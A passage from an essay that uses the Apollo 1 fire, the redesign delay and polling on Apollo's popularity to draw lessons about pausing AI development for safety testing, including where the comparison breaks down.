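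Apollo 7, the first flight with a crew, took off on 11 October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire and nearly 20 months after Grissom's crew had been due to fly. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon nine months later, on 20 July 1969, more than five months before the deadline. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost had risen by $472 million after the fire, or about 2 percent, mostly because the launches took longer.

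A country can therefore stop for a long time to fix a safety problem and still win a race. But the fire probably delayed the landing by much less than 20 months. The Saturn V rocket did not make its first test flight until November 1967. The lunar module, which would land on the Moon, was already late before the fire and did not carry astronauts until March 1969. NASA would have had to wait for both anyway. *Chariots for Apollo* explains that the accident gave these and other parts of the programme time to catch up. A safety pause delays a project less when other parts of it are also late, just as a government test of an AI model delays a company less if it can train its next model meanwhile.

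The Soviet program also had setbacks. Its new Soyuz spacecraft crashed in April 1967, killing the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov, and its Moon rocket failed on its first two launches in 1969. If the Soviets had landed in 1968, Americans might remember the Apollo redesign as the reason they lost, even though it would have been just as necessary. We cannot infer from the result of one race how much delay the next one will allow.

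NASA was still willing to take risks for the race after the fire. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V to carry people. The lunar module was not ready, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviets might soon send cosmonauts on a similar trip.

For safety objections, the most important fact about the delay is that it came after three men had died. Nobody knows whether NASA would have accepted even a short delay in 1966 in response to Paige's letter. Brooke and Percy worried that without the disaster, the programme's shortcomings "might never have come to light".

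### How popular Apollo was

In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, the space historian Roger Launius (2003) compared polls from the Apollo period and found little evidence that the public was united behind the program, although people who want a new national effort often remember it that way. Throughout the 1960s, most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except in a poll at the time of the landing in July 1969, when 53 percent did. Between 45 and 60 percent thought the government was spending too much on space.

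| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the space budget? (summer 1965) | One third wanted to cut it, 16% to raise it |
| Change the space budget? (about three and a half years later) | 40% wanted to cut it, 14% to raise it |
| Was Apollo worth the cost? (July 1969) | 53% said yes |

Poll answers depended on the wording of the question. October 1965 was the only time more than half of Americans supported government spending to send astronauts to the Moon. Opinion was also more favourable around the flight of Apollo 8, when, according to Scientific American's *Apollo 8*, about 30 percent wanted the government to do more in space and about 30 percent wanted it to do less. Many people seem to have admired the astronauts and liked NASA but preferred to spend the money on something else.

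Launius concludes that Apollo went ahead because of Cold War politics, not public demand. In *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (2017), he adds that NASA depended on a small group of supporters and a much larger group that accepted the status quo. Politicians could therefore pursue national greatness without a majority that thought it worth the price, much as they can now resist AI safety rules that most voters want.

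These polls measured opinion on spending, so they cannot show how people would have judged a delay for safety. But most of the public doubted the project was worth its cost, so the deadline mattered less to them than to the officials running the program, and they were unlikely to punish a president for landing in 1970.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The review board treated reliability as "a requirement common to both safety and mission success". Kennedy's goal included bringing the crew home, so a landing that killed them would have failed. Some AI safety work also helps the product succeed, since customers do not want an agent that breaks into other people's networks. But a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen has done what its user asked. Its developer could lead the world in sales and capability while other people bore the harm, so the wish to win gives AI developers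 less reason for caution than it gave NASA.

Apollo's main risks also fell on volunteers. A few weeks before the fire, Grissom said that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life", and hoped that an accident would not delay the programme. He had accepted the known risks of spaceflight, but not the risk of a fire that nobody had prepared for. After the fire, the surviving astronauts had a say in deciding when the spacecraft was fit to fly. A hospital patient whose treatment stops because of an AI-assisted cyberattack has not volunteered. In this respect AI is closer to Starfish Prime, which damaged a British satellite, or to West Ford, where astronomers had to live with a decision made by another country's air force.

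NASA ran the whole American Moon program, so it could ground every crewed Apollo flight at once. An AI company that pauses to fix a safety problem, by contrast, cannot make its rivals pause too.

The most important difference is that AI development has no deadline like the one for the Moon landing. NASA's managers knew in 1967 that they had until the end of 1969, so they could estimate how long the repairs would take and compare that with the time left. Without a deadline, nobody can make the same comparison when an official says there is no time to test an AI model.
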